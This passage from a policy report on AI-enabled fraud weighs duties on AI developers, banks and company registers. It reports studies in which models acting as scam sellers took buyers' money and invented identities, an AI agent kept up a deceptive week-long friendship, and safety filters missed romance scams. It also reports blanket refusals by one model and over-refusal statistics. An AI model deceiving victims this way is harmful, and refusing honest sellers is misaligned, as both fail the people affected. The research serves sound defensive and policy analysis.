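Safeguards therefore seem to make a large difference, though the comparison is imperfect because Mai and colleagues did not test the same two models with their safeguards intact. They found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to give more help. Mistral Medium, an ordinary commercial model, had the highest average on a separate scale of how much an answer added to a web search, so developers who do have safeguards also differ. Disguising the purpose of a request raised the average score by 0.86 points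 for usable material and 1.20 for information, and more skilled attempts would probably raise scores further.

The study covered only text, although much reported AI-related fraud involves images and video. The experts also estimated from experience what a web search would have found, without running the searches.

A bigger limitation for policy is that few frauds fail because the criminals lack instructions. Joan's callers already knew how to frighten a parent. A gang that wants to frighten a thousand parents needs people to talk to them, and a model might do that without giving any criminal advice.

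### Models that do the talking

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Megan Squire (2026) of the security company F-Secure tested ten current models by having each play a seller who offers free patio furniture online and charges $70 for delivery in advance. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, who had one of four personalities, ranging from trusting to wary. Each model had 30 conversations with each type of buyer, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

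| Seller | Conversations | Buyer paid in advance | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models | 720 | 544 | 69 | 30 | 77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | 120 | 90 | 0 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 120 | 78 | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 120 | 25 | 7 | 88 | 0 |
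| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

This looks like the opposite of what Mai and colleagues found, but their questions were about committing a crime. Squire's instructions never used the word "scam" or said that the furniture did not exist, and only contained hints, such as telling the seller to discourage buyers from collecting it. Among the conversations where Squire could read the model's reasoning, the model treated the sale as a possible scam in 472, and the buyer still lost money in 133 of those. In some, the model reasoned that it did intend to deliver the furniture.

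That reasoning is more reasonable than it sounds, because an honest seller with a van might give an AI assistant fairly similar instructions. Squire gave every model the same seller's instructions and included no honest seller for comparison. Grok refused all 120 times, which protected every buyer, but nobody knows whether it would also refuse an honest seller.

Opus usually dealt with the uncertainty better. In 88 conversations it went on selling but let the buyer pay when the furniture arrived, which prevents a scammer from collecting any money and costs an honest seller little. A developer can train a model to behave this way without having to work out which sellers are honest, so a legal duty could reasonably include it. This works for goods that a buyer can inspect, but it would not help Joan, whose caller wanted money and was not selling goods.

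The buyers in the test were models that knew they were in a simulation, so the 61% figure does not predict how many people would pay. The wary buyer, who wanted some sign that the seller was a real, traceable person, paid in only 21% of the conversations where the seller neither refused nor stopped with a warning. The most compliant sellers convinced this buyer by inventing a name and phone number. Mai and colleagues cite a test on people, by Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen, in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers.

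Running both sides of every conversation cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents for each payment. Even if human victims paid a hundred times less often, the cost would be $2.50 for each $35 or $70 stolen.

*FraudBench* (Wei et al., 2026) measures how readily models behave fraudulently themselves. According to Squire, its scenarios are single exchanges with a user, and it scores the model's answer, not what happens to a victim. It would therefore miss the difference between Opus and GPT in the table, which depends on who ended up with the money.

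### A week of friendly messages

Romance scams are even harder for a developer to recognise, because the criminals spend weeks on ordinary conversation before they mention money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations between 2022 and 2025, mostly in South-East Asian compounds where gangs hold trafficked workers. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff handled the first contact and the friendly chat, and senior staff took over to extract the money. From late 2024 the researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies.

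They then tested whether AI could replace the workers. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two strangers, one of whom was really an AI agent built mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and on the last day 46% installed a harmless app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human.

Those percentages represent about ten people and four people. The volunteers came mostly from a university community and were told to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The human partners had six hours of training, much less practice than a real scammer has. They also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app. The study shows that an AI agent can keep up a false friendship for a week, but it is weak evidence that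 AI does this better than an experienced criminal.

Gressel and colleagues also tested three automatic filters that developers offer to companies building on their models. The tests used 250 invented conversations of each kind.

| Share of conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online selling scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
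| Romance scams, before any request for money | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers found that every flag on the romance conversations was a mistake. One filter had classed an affectionate joke about somebody's awkwardness as harassment. OpenAI's and Google's filters look for abusive language, so their failure to detect scams is unsurprising. Llama Guard's results are more informative because it caught nearly every tax scam, in which the criminal threatens the victim, but none of the romance scams, in which the criminal is kind.

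The filters checked each message separately. A developer that reviews whole accounts might notice one user courting thirty people under thirty names, but the study did not test that. Gressel and colleagues recommend this kind of long-term monitoring, but if a gang leaves the financial part to a human, the developer may never see the request for money.

### The scammers that developers caught

The developers' own reports are the best evidence on monitoring, because criminals use their services and sometimes tell them a great deal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Paid adverts on social media led the men to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". The gang also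 had ChatGPT write daily reports on each victim, including an estimate of how much the gang could take in a final payment. One user who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

A developer that passed such a list to the police or the victims' banks could save some of the money, so this case strongly supports a duty to report.

Developers do not always find the gangs by themselves, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which ran investment, romance and gambling scams and made pictures of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI began investigating it after a lead from WhatsApp. In a separate case, a gang happened to send a scam text to one of OpenAI's own investigators. A duty to share warnings with platforms and banks might therefore catch more gangs than a duty on each developer to watch its own users.

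OpenAI and Anthropic cannot tell how much fraud they miss, so the number of accounts they ban does not show how well their monitoring works. Banning 1,000 scam accounts in a year would be excellent if the service had 1,100 of them, but would hardly matter if it had 100,000. The published cases are also selected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Anthropic also admits that its safeguards did not work uniformly, and that in one surveillance case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. An earlier Anthropic report (2025) included a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen card data and services that created false identities, but a list of cases cannot show how common each one is.

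The losses are uncertain too. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that the dating gang was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but could not verify either figure. Criminals may exaggerate to impress their managers. The reports also do not follow a gang after its ban. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) acknowledges that scam centres very often try to start again after a disruption. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of the people it banned appeared to use several AI models, so a ban by one company may remove only some of their tools.

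These companies have reasons to present AI's role in fraud as small and their own vigilance as effective. Still, OpenAI reported that the scam operations it banned in 2025 mostly added AI to old methods and that most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation, which fits what the insiders told Gressel and colleagues. In the dating case, OpenAI thought targeted advertising was a key reason people responded. If so, a platform that checked its advertisers could have disrupted the gang as much as OpenAI did.

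### Voice-cloning services

A company that sells only cloned voices does not have to guess what the customer intends, because it can ask the speaker for consent.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio. Four of the six companies had no technical check on consent and only asked the customer to tick a box or make a similar statement. The other two made misuse harder, one of them by building the clone from a recording of the speaker reading out a statement of consent. Four of the six companies required only a name, an email address or both to open an account.

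Those companies may have changed their products in the 21 months since. Consumer Reports tested what the services allowed, not whether criminals used them, so the test doesn't show that Joan's callers would have chosen one. But some companies selling much the same product did check for consent, which shows that leaving the checks out was a choice. The results also suggest that the market had not made consent checks standard, which is the usual argument for requiring them by law.

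Criminals do not need an especially good voice clone to fool people. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Joan was also frightened and in a hurry, which probably made the clone harder to recognise.

Marking the output would help her less, even if her phone company checked for the mark during the call. A phone line carries only part of the sound, which can damage a mark even when nobody tries to remove it.

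### Open-weight models

Every safeguard in the first table depends on the developer still controlling the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, because the developer can stop offering the files but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew the code for a voice model it had published weeks earlier, after finding that people were using it in ways it had not intended, but those who had already downloaded the model could keep it.

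The limit matters more because open-weight models do not seem far behind the best ones, and fraud does not seem to need the best. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the strongest models by about three months on average. Gressel and colleagues built their convincing false friend on models from 2024 and early 2025, so criminals can probably now download something at least as capable. In Squire's test, the open-weight models took the buyer's money in 76% of conversations, compared with 40% for the four closed ones, and four of the six open-weight models cost under half a cent per payment. In the British institute's test, the most helpful model for producing criminal material was a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, with its safeguards removed.

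A duty on the closed developers might still help. All 34 insiders used ChatGPT although free models were available, which suggests that convenience and quality matter even to organised gangs. Their managers, who feared surveillance by the Chinese government, also strictly forbade them to use Chinese models. A well-known duty to monitor and report might therefore deter some gangs from using commercial services, although in this case they used a different company's model instead.

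Many users of open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them, as Squire did. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company dedicated to hosting models knows which ones its customers are using, and that developers could work with it on monitoring. A duty on anyone who hosts a model would therefore reach further than a duty on those who train one, but it would not reach a gang with its own computers. Anthropic met this limit in a case unrelated to fraud, when it banned a user who had built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The ban stopped the design work, but the finished system kept running on local models.

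A government could go further and forbid the release of capable open-weight models. This would be hard to justify for fraud alone. Hospitals and banks use these models to keep confidential data on their own machines, and researchers need them to study how models behave. Kapoor and colleagues argue that harm should be measured as marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what criminals could already do with closed models and older technology. A person can write a scam message in two minutes, so the added risk is mostly that criminals could produce more of them. A ban would also leave existing models in circulation, and they are good enough for fraud.

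### What honest users pay

Filters are poorly suited to stopping fraud because many honest customers also ask for persuasive messages with deadlines, and a stricter filter refuses more of them. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2024) tested models on 250 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. That figure is a poor guide to current models because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the test uses deliberately confusing questions. Filters against chemical and biological weapons affect fewer honest customers, since few ask for anything close to a nerve agent recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that such filters made a commercial model refuse only 0.38 percentage points more of its normal traffic.

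Llama Guard flagged one of the 250 ordinary chats, or 0.4%, but even a small error rate matters for a large service. If a service handled 100 million conversations a month and 10,000 of them were tax scams (an invented figure), the filter would catch about 9,760 scams and flag about 400,000 honest conversations, or 41 for every scam caught. A sample of 250 chats is too small to give a precise rate, but even a rate ten times lower would mean about four honest conversations flagged for every scam caught. A developer could use such flags to choose accounts to review, but not to ban people.

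A filter that blocked scam text would also affect victims and their relatives. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to carry them out. Someone who pastes in a suspicious text to ask whether it is genuine sends the developer the same words as the scammer who wrote it. If Joan had received the plea from "Mark" as a message, the filter might have stopped her checking it.

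Wrong bans do more harm than wrong refusals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's automatic systems have deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users can often appeal only to another AI system. These are social networks, not AI services, but an AI developer facing fines for missed fraudsters would also have reason to ban suspects before checking carefully. People increasingly keep their work in AI accounts, so a duty to ban suspects should come with a right to human review.

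Monitoring also means that a company reads, or has software read, what people type in private. Some of those people are victims. In the network that WhatsApp reported, OpenAI found conversations about detention, attempts to escape, and whether people the gang had trafficked and forced to work could be prosecuted. A developer that reported such an account to the police as a fraudster's might get a trafficked worker arrested. Gressel and colleagues want governments to treat people forced into crime as victims and give them immunity. A reporting duty would be safer in countries that do this.

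Fixed costs are the main burden on small developers. A hypothetical team of five investigators at £80,000 each would cost £400,000 a year, which is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns £1 billion and 40% for one that earns £1 million. The weapons filters that Sharma and colleagues tested also added 23.7% to the computing a model needed. Matching the duty to the product would be better than exempting small companies, because a small company can sell voice clones to anyone and criminals could look for the exempt ones. A consent check is cheap and makes few mistakes, so every voice-cloning company could run one, while only the large general services would need a team of investigators. The check would still block some honest users, including people who have lost their voice to illness and want to rebuild it from old recordings. The law would need to let a person approve exceptions for them.

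### How to find out whether a duty lowers losses

None of the tests measured losses. They counted answers, simulated payments and installed apps, and the developers counted bans. The effect on losses depends on four things multiplied together:

*share of losses prevented = h × s × n × u*

Here *h* is the share of fraud losses in which the criminals use a company-hosted model, *s* is the share of those cases that the companies stop, *n* is the share of the stopped criminals who do not continue with another tool, and *u* is the share of the money that they could not have stolen without AI.

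Suppose, with invented figures, that the four numbers are 60%, 40%, 25% and 30%. The duty then prevents 1.8% of losses, or about £10 million of Britain's £576.4 million of APP fraud in 2025. If criminals had no easy substitute and *n* rose to 75%, it would prevent 5.4%, or about £31 million. Monitoring twice as well would only double the losses prevented, so a government gains little from perfect monitoring while criminals can easily go elsewhere. Nobody has good estimates of any of the four numbers, and the studies described here mostly concern *s*.

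Banks and developers could estimate *n* and *u* together if they shared data. When OpenAI or Anthropic bans a gang, the gang's messages sometimes contain the account numbers to which victims had to send money. Banks could check how much money reached those accounts, and any later accounts of the same gang, in the weeks before and after the ban, and compare this with payments to gangs that nobody banned in the same period. If the payments recovered after a week, the ban had disrupted the gang only for that week, but if they stayed low, the gang had depended on the service.

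A government could phase in consent checks at voice-cloning companies, drawing lots to decide which companies start six months before the others. Researchers with a colleague's permission to use their voice could pose as customers to test the checks, much as Findley's team did with company formation. If the cloned audio carried marks identifying the tool that made it, researchers could use recordings from victims' phones to see whether scam calls moved from companies with checks to those without, or to voices with no mark.

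A consent duty would still have to reduce total losses. Police and banks could record whether each victim of a "Hi Mum" or "Hi Dad" scam heard a voice or only read a text, which British statistics do not currently separate. The duty should reduce the calls but not the texts. If losses from calls fell by £5 million but losses from texts rose by the same amount, criminals would have switched methods and victims would be no better off.

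## Can criminals with AI deceive or avoid the gatekeepers?

Criminals who lose access to one AI service can often switch to another, so stopping them still depends heavily on banks and professionals. Relying on these gatekeepers assumes that they can tell who their customers are and that criminals cannot manage without them. AI could make it easier for criminals both to hide their identities and to manage without gatekeepers.

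### Fake customers

To open a bank account online, a customer usually photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or short video, and software compares the faces. A notary who meets a client by video call makes much the same comparison by eye. Convincing synthetic faces could defeat both checks.

FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes cases that national authorities reported. In one country, criminals combined details from stolen identity documents with their own to create "hybrid" identities, then used these to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. In another, fraudsters made a fake news report in which synthetic versions of well-known presenters covered a bogus company's share offering. They moved the money into crypto wallets, using deepfakes to pass identity checks. FATF does not name the countries or count the cases, so the examples show that such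 deception can work but not how often it does. In November 2024, FinCEN warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly identity documents that had been altered or generated by computer.

Other deepfake frauds don't need to defeat the bank's identity check. In Hong Kong, an employee of an engineering firm joined a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues and then sent the money himself. The payment would have passed even a perfect identity check, because it came from a genuine customer. FATF, apparently describing the same case, puts the loss at $25 million and reports that the authorities froze part of it. Jagtiani and colleagues give $3.2 million, probably because they took the $25 million for Hong Kong dollars. They also describe a case in the United Arab Emirates in which the gatekeeper was deceived. A clone of an executive's voice persuaded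 a bank manager to approve a $35 million transfer, although the manager had spoken to the executive before.

In Britain, criminals seem to use real people's accounts more than invented identities. FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime* reports that Cifas, which runs a shared database of fraud cases, recorded more than 63,000 cases of identity fraud involving bank accounts in 2025, up 10%. Cifas also recorded more than 106,000 cases in which people misused their own accounts, cards or other financial products, up 43%. Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025* reports a 455% rise in identity fraud on instant and easy-access accounts, but the starting number was probably small, since identity fraud across all bank accounts rose only 10%.

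BioCatch found a 16% rise in reported mule activity in 2025 across nine British financial institutions with over 100 million accounts. None of these figures separates out cases that involved AI, and a rise may partly reflect better detection. Still, the student who lent out an account for Joan's £20,000 would pass any selfie check, because the face and passport are genuine.

### Fake documents

There is less evidence on notaries and property sales. FATF extends its warning to the professions because legal and other services increasingly take place entirely online. A criminal could pose as the owner of a mortgage-free house and try to sell it, and a notary or solicitor who only compares a face with a passport might be deceived. Paying the proceeds only into an account that the owner has held for years adds a second check, which a synthetic face does not help to defeat.

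Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) describes five British companies that filed false and sometimes forged accounts, claiming turnovers of up to £642 million. They had no genuine business, and named reputable accountants and solicitors as their auditors without those firms' knowledge. The High Court shut the companies down. Companies House does not attribute the forgeries to AI, and the paperwork was poor. AI could make such accounts consistent and well written, which would remove a useful clue, but a phone call to the supposed auditor would still expose them.

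Gatekeepers can also watch what customers do after the identity check, since a criminal who passes it with a convincing fake face still has to move the money. According to FATF, some authorities tell banks to look for rapid payments to newly opened accounts, withdrawals immediately after a deposit, several customers using one device, and IP addresses that do not match a customer's profile.

### What gatekeepers gain from AI

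Banks are keeping up with criminals who pretend to be the customer. UK Finance reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, 11% more than the year before. That was 70p of every £1 criminals tried to steal. Losses to this type of fraud fell slightly in the same year, which is stronger evidence because the banks themselves estimate how much fraud they prevent. UK Finance also tested with a large online platform whether shared intelligence could improve the screening of adverts, and the platform detected 30% more fraudulent ones.

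AI can reduce false alarms, which are the main drawback of stricter checks. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) tested a language model's ability to detect scam messages. Used alone, the model wrongly flagged 17.2% of honest messages, but this fell to 3.5% when it looked up confirmed scams and company policies before judging each message. The experiment used messages, not payments, and the paper cites other research in which small edits to scam messages greatly increased models' mistakes.

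AI can also save investigators' time. Jagtiani and colleagues imagine a regional bank with 800 alerts a day, which take 15 minutes each to review and are false about nine times in ten. An AI assistant that groups and summarises the alerts could halve the number that staff must review and cut the time for each to nine minutes. The daily workload would fall from 200 hours to 60, freeing staff to phone customers. However, Jagtiani and colleagues expect fraud operations to cost 10 to 15% more in the first six to twelve months, while banks run old and new systems together.

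They also warn that several AI systems trained on the same past frauds may all miss the same new one. They compare this to Zillow, an American property company that lost $881 million in 2021 after several linked models overestimated house prices together. They recommend that a bank slow a payment and ask a person when its models disagree.

### Buying time

Jagtiani and colleagues argue that a bank can stop a fraud without being sure it is one. They consider a slow response a bigger weakness than inaccurate prediction, because criminals now often finish within minutes. They propose that software flag a company's payment yellow or red if the recipient is new, the amount is unusual or payments have suddenly become frequent. Staff would then call whoever requested the payment, using a number already on file, and record the answer before releasing the money. The call adds about three minutes,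 though some genuine large payments that once cleared in a few minutes might take 15 to 20. Payments above a limit such as $500,000 would require a call even if the software had not flagged them.

The call reaches the real executive by a route the criminals do not control, so the quality of their fake does not matter. It also happens while the money can still be saved. In a survey that Jagtiani and colleagues cite, only 22% of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% in 2023.

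A bank can hold a payment on much weaker suspicion than it needs to refuse one. Call the chance that a payment is fraudulent *p*, the amount *L*, the chance that the truth comes out during the hold *r*, and the cost of the delay to an honest customer *c*. A hold is worthwhile when

*p · r · L > (1 − p) · c*

As an invented example, suppose a payment is £20,000, a hold exposes three in ten frauds, and the delay costs an honest customer £10. The bank should then hold the payment if the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 600. If refusing it would cost an honest customer £500, refusal makes sense only if that chance is above about 1 in 40.

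The argument depends on *r*, which varies greatly between frauds. A company's bank or finance team can ring the real executive, but Joan's bank has no number for Mark. If it rang Joan, she would confirm the payment. A hold would help her mainly by delaying the payment past the five o'clock deadline. Criminals could respond by setting later deadlines, but that would give Mark more time to ring home.

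A short delay does much less to stop investment scams, the most costly type of APP fraud, because the victim may have trusted the criminal for months. British banks can already hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and a hold that long gives relatives or the police time to talk to the victim.

Jagtiani and colleagues do not have direct evidence that delays reduce losses. Their times are estimates, and they cite a 2% fall in British APP losses in 2024 as a sign that interrupting payments works, but losses rose by 19% the next year. Individual cases give some support. In April 2025, two vulnerable customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The visit created a delay that a banking app removes, and a member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in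 their van and arrested them.

### Setting up a company without a professional

An accountant can fill in forms, draft contracts and keep the books for Daniel Reeve, who fronts the shell company in Joan's case, and can also provide a signature that banks and investors trust. In much of continental Europe, a notary also has a legal monopoly. AI can now do much of the paperwork, but it can only forge the signature, and it does not remove the notary's monopoly.

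Criminals in Britain could avoid the work of setting up companies long before AI. Tax Policy Associates traces large-scale company fraud to 2001, when the government allowed online filing without changing the rules. In 2017, someone set up thousands of British companies overnight with directors in the Philippines, and the resulting tax fraud cost at least £50 million. Similar schemes since then could have cost £1 billion. Criminals could also find helpers who ignored the law. Three linked firms helped register more than 11,000 companies, mostly for clients in China, without any anti-money-laundering checks, until the High Court shut them down.

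AI therefore changes British company formation less than it changes what happens afterwards. If Reeve has an AI model prepare the shell company's books, an accountant with a duty to report suspicions may never see them. The number of criminals who have replaced accountants with AI in this way is unknown.

A government can respond by reserving more tasks for supervised professionals. Companies House, which registers British companies, plans to accept filings from third parties only if they are authorised agents under anti-money-laundering supervision. That would exclude firms like the three above, but it would not stop Reeve from filing his own forms with the help of AI.

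### When the company register checks identity

Since 18 November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity. They can do this online through the government's service or through an authorised agent, often an accountant. Agents had verified 783,000 people by the end of March 2026, about a fifth of the total, so the company register still partly relies on the professions. Companies House had suspended 74 agents and removed another 56.

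The register has an advantage over any accountant or notary because Reeve cannot look for a more careless register in the same country. It also holds every company's records, so its staff can search for one address or director behind hundreds of companies.

Early reports probably overstated how much the checks reduced registrations. According to City AM's *New Companies House ID rule triggers 30 per cent slump in registrations*, people registered 18,199 companies in the week before the checks began and fewer than 13,000 in each of the five weeks before Christmas. But the week before the checks was unusually busy, probably because some founders hurried to avoid them, and registrations are usually low in late autumn. In the same quarter of 2024, the average was about 13,800 a week.

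The fall is much smaller over whole quarters. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK, October to December 2025* gives 184,888 new companies, 2% more than a year earlier, although the checks applied for only the last six weeks. Its *Incorporated companies in the UK, January to March 2026* gives 204,612, about 3% fewer than a year earlier. The clearest fall is for April to June, from 209,798 in 2025 (Companies House, *Incorporated companies in the UK April to June 2025*, 2025) to 192,287 in 2026 (Companies House, *Incorporated companies in the UK*, 2026), a drop of about 8%. Registrations had already been falling by nearly 4% a year before the checks, and a rise in fees in February 2026 may explain some of the remaining fall.

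The fall in new companies does not necessarily mean that fewer are fraudulent. Graham Barrow, an expert on corporate filings quoted in City AM, welcomed the fall but saw more "paid-for proxy directors", who sell the use of their identities. Reeve, who takes £500 to pose as an owner, is one of them. The check confirms his identity but does not cover the purpose of his company, which an accountant would have to ask about.

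Companies House has made the UK's company register more accurate by requiring identity verification. Its *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90% of live companies had complied after a year and that the checks had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data. Criminals are probably overrepresented among the remaining half a million or so companies, since honest directors have more reason to comply. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that fines are capped at £2,000 and that the government has not said when the checks will cover limited partnerships or companies that act as directors of other companies.

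Enforcement has so far been modest. In the year to March 2026, Companies House referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, which opened 19 investigations. In the first convictions, in September 2026, a court fined three directors, none of them accused of fraud, between £80 and £307, according to The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Two had verified their identities late, and the third had let one of them act as a director before verifying.

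### Crypto exchanges

Cryptocurrency lets criminals move money without a bank, but they usually still need an exchange. Most victims have pounds or dollars and must buy the coins from somebody, and most criminals eventually want to sell the coins for money they can spend on rent or wages. Between the purchase and the sale, the coins can pass through unhosted wallets, which no company controls.

A government could make exchanges at either end responsible. An exchange could hold a new customer's first large withdrawal and check its destination against wallet addresses that earlier victims have reported. The government could also require the exchange to repay victims if it skipped these steps. Britain's reimbursement requirement does not cover a transfer from Joan's bank to her own account at an exchange.

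But criminals can choose an exchange abroad. In FATF's case of the fake news presenters, the wallet provider was on foreign sanctions lists. Criminals may also have less need to cash out if their suppliers accept stablecoins, whose value is tied to an ordinary currency. FATF has published a separate report on stablecoins in unhosted wallets, according to Singapore's Ministry of Law's *FATF Publications* (2026). A duty is therefore more dependable if it falls on the exchange where the victim buys the coins, because victims usually choose a well-known company in their own country, or follow a criminal's instructions to open an account with one.

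### Crimes with no payment to stop

Some AI-enabled crimes never involve a payment from the victim.

| Crime | Who could refuse the criminal | What they could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking for a ransom | The exchange that converts the ransom | The damage before payment |
| Fake sexual images | The image tool's developer; app stores and card networks that serve it; platforms that carry the images | Images from free tools, shared privately |
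| Harassment | Online platforms and phone companies | New accounts and numbers |
| Sabotage, or hacking to spy | Usually no financial firm | Almost all of the harm |

Payment firms still have some influence when criminals use a paid tool. A company that sells software for making fake nude images needs to take card payments, as the sellers of counterfeit medicines did, so card networks can threaten the bank that serves it. This pressure does not affect someone who uses a free open-weight model.

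Developers can also recognise sexual image abuse more easily than fraud. A plea for money could come from a real son, but a request to undress a classmate in a photograph is clearly harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow an exception for such material, and FATF lists synthetic images of child sexual abuse among the uses of cheap AI tools. A duty to prevent such images is therefore easier to justify than a duty to pay for scams.

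Criminals' requests for help with hacking are harder to tell from legitimate ones because security staff ask AI models many of the same questions. FATF describes an exception in which AI coding assistants recommend software packages that do not exist, as they sometimes do, and criminals then publish malicious packages under those names. The assistant's developer can prevent this by checking that a package is genuine before recommending it, without judging anyone's intentions. The public libraries that host the packages can also remove the malicious ones.

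Even good evidence that banks can stop scams would therefore be a poor argument against developer duties in general. By Anderljung and Hazell's reasoning, stricter controls on the AI are easier to defend when the harm is severe and nobody can intervene later, as with sabotage of a hospital or power grid.

### When an AI agent makes the payment

Suppose Joan asks an AI assistant to find and pay a plumber. The assistant finds a fake business and sends it £900 in advance. Nobody deceived Joan directly, and she may not have known whom she was paying.

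Coyle explains that, under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the customer consented in the form agreed with the payment firm, usually with a PIN or fingerprint. If Joan approved the £900 with her fingerprint, the payment is authorised even though the assistant chose the plumber. If she had given the assistant standing permission to pay, she made no decision about this payment, but Coyle thinks the law may still treat it as authorised. The reimbursement requirement, however, is for people who were tricked, and its exception for careless customers assumes that a person made the mistake. The rules could therefore fail to cover the loss, leaving it with Joan or her bank.

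Other rules might help Joan. The payment firm has to prove that it checked the customer's identity properly, and it generally has to refund the payment if the law required strong authentication and the firm did not apply it. But Coyle cites a decision by Britain's financial ombudsman that someone who gives another person unrestricted use of a card and PIN may have authorised the payments that follow. Standing permission for an AI agent looks similar. Joan would be better off with a credit card, because issuers commonly suspend a disputed charge while they investigate, whereas a bank transfer takes her money immediately.

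Agents also change who is best placed to prevent the loss. Banks look for hesitation or unusual behaviour while a customer uses the app, but those clues may be missing when an agent pays. The agent's developer has a record of the search, the plumber's messages and the invoice. The developer's software also decides whether to pay, so the developer acts as a gatekeeper.

A criminal who finds a way to deceive one copy of an assistant can probably deceive every other copy until the developer fixes it, so losses could mount quickly. A simple rule would require an assistant to get its user's approval, or wait a set time, before paying a new recipient. The wait would give the developer or the bank time to stop the remaining payments once the first victims complained.

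### How to tell whether gatekeepers are losing ground

The number of fake accounts that banks detect is a poor measure, because it rises when criminals make more of them and also when banks get better at finding them. Other measurements would be more informative:

- The share of attempted unauthorised fraud that banks stop. This was 70p in every £1 in 2025, and a steady fall would suggest that criminals are getting better at posing as customers.
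- The share of mule accounts that criminals opened with false identities, compared with accounts they rented from real people. A rising share of false identities would suggest that AI is defeating the checks. A rising share of rented accounts would suggest that the checks work and criminals are going round them.
- The share of companies used in fraud whose directors had passed the identity check. If it climbs towards 100% while the number of such frauds stays the same, criminals have switched to front directors like Reeve.
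- The share of held payments that customers cancel after a warning or a call, split by type of scam. This would give a real value for *r*.

A regulator could estimate how many false accounts banks miss by choosing recently opened accounts at random and asking the holders to prove their identity in person. If three accounts in a thousand were false, a sample of 1,000 would typically include between one and five, too few to reveal a trend. A sample of 10,000 would usually include between 25 and 35, enough for the regulator to notice if the rate doubled.

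Police could also track what criminals pay for a rented bank account or a front director, since they often seize the messages in which gangs agree these prices. If the price of an account rose from £300 to £1,000, accounts would probably have become harder to get, even if banks were detecting fewer money mules. A fall to £50 would suggest that the gatekeepers were becoming less effective.
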